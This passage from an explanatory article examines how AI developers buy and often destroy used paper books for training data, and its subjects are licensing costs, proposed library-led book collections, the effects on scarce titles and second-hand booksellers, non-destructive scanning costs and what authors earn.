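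The cost model gives some idea of the price. A file sold without permission to train replaces a purchased and scanned paperback, so it is worth about $21, plus a little for the cleaner text. Including permission adds the value of the expected damages it removes, which is another $300 at a 10 per cent risk. Publishers dislike selling files without permission because they would give up most of the value of a training licence. But if a developer can buy a title used, the publisher may well earn nothing from it otherwise. A publisher with 10,000 backlist titles that nobody has asked to license could earn $210,000 from each developer by selling the files without permission.

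Shared collections would spare developers from scanning the same books repeatedly. Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* describes the largest recent one, Institutional Books 1.0, which holds 983,004 public-domain volumes (242 billion tokens) from Harvard's library. It is nearly as large as the million titles in the cost model and has no licence fee. But its books are too old to teach a model about modern medicine.

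Several groups want to add books still in copyright. Cohen, who runs Northeastern University's library, and Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance proposed a collection led by research libraries, which already hold many books in digital form. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) sets out the final plan and argues that access has so far gone to companies with the money to license or scrape, leaving out academic researchers and smaller public-interest organisations. Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025) grew out of talks with European libraries. Tarkowski and colleagues used HathiTrust, the universities' shared library of scans, as a model and noted that such a collection need not be open to everyone. A trust could hold the files and decide who may use them and for what.

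These projects would mostly help universities and non-profits. A collection that served commercial developers would lose the public-interest argument that makes its fair-use defence attractive. It would also give copies to other organisations, which Judge Alsup's reasoning on scanning does not cover. So the companies now buying the most paper books are the least likely to be able to replace them with a library collection.

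### What buying paper does to books, booksellers and authors

The loss of books is smaller than the phrase "destroying millions of books" suggests, and it varies from book to book. The blog bruceb cites Brown's estimate that companies may have destroyed more than 50 million books to feed AI, and compares it with the at least 320 million that Americans pulp, recycle or throw away each year. Both numbers are rough. Rare Book Monthly describes most of the books bought for AI as old, often dated and of little value to collectors. Destroying one copy of a paperback bestseller with a million in circulation has almost no effect on its availability.

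But pulping mainly removes surplus copies of common books, while a developer that wants one copy of everything also takes scarce ones. In a discussion under a longer version of his article, Brown said that two of the four books he sold were the only copies on the market, one of them a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya. He expected almost all such titles to survive in libraries, but thought several companies buying the same way could use up the market supply of tens of thousands of scarce books. Allan Stypeck of Second Story Books, near Washington, told Dow Jones that he worried about selling the last copy of a truly scarce title.

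bruceb reports that Kenneth Heafield, whose start-up Last Token supplies books to developers, wrote that his company destroys the books "to keep things legal per Bartz v Anthropic". The ruling did not strictly require this. Because companies cannot safely share scans under the law, ten developers that want the same obscure book need ten paper copies, whereas with licences they would need none.

Books can be scanned without damage, and Brown argues that Anthropic could have done so for "a few extra million" dollars. Oxford Duplication Centre charges at least £0.35 a page (*Bulk Book Scanning & Digitisation*), or £105 for a 300-page book. But Google scanned library books without cutting them for about $16 each, only $10 more than the destructive service. A company working at that scale might therefore spend an extra $10 million on a million books, so Brown's figure is low but not absurd. Elon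 Musk has said that he asked SpaceX's AI team to keep rare books and scan them "the hard way". SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment.

Second-hand booksellers have gained the most. Brown quotes a South African dealer who would otherwise have dumped volumes of Afrikaans poetry and local history, and an American one who said that 80 per cent of the books sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for 15 or 20 years. Some dealers refused the orders, and one took "a massive hit" to the shop's marketplace rating after cancelling them. The income may not last, since a developer needs to buy each title only once. DuPont's orders stopped after two months, and Brown expects the rush to end soon.

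Authors earn no royalties when AI developers buy used books. ISBNdb, the database company that briefly advertised books for AI developers, argued that buying used copies does not deprive creators of income because somebody has already paid for them once, TechSpot reported. That is true of the paper copies, since authors would earn nothing if readers bought them second-hand either, but courts are considering whether authors are owed anything for the training. A million used books at $13 each would bring second-hand sellers $13 million and authors nothing. If a developer licensed the same million titles at $190 each and publishers split the fees equally with authors, the authors would receive $95 million.

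Authors would earn a little if developers bought new copies. A paperback royalty is often around a dollar, so a million new books might earn authors about $1 million in total. Developers could easily afford this, but many of the titles they want have been out of print for decades and can only be bought used.
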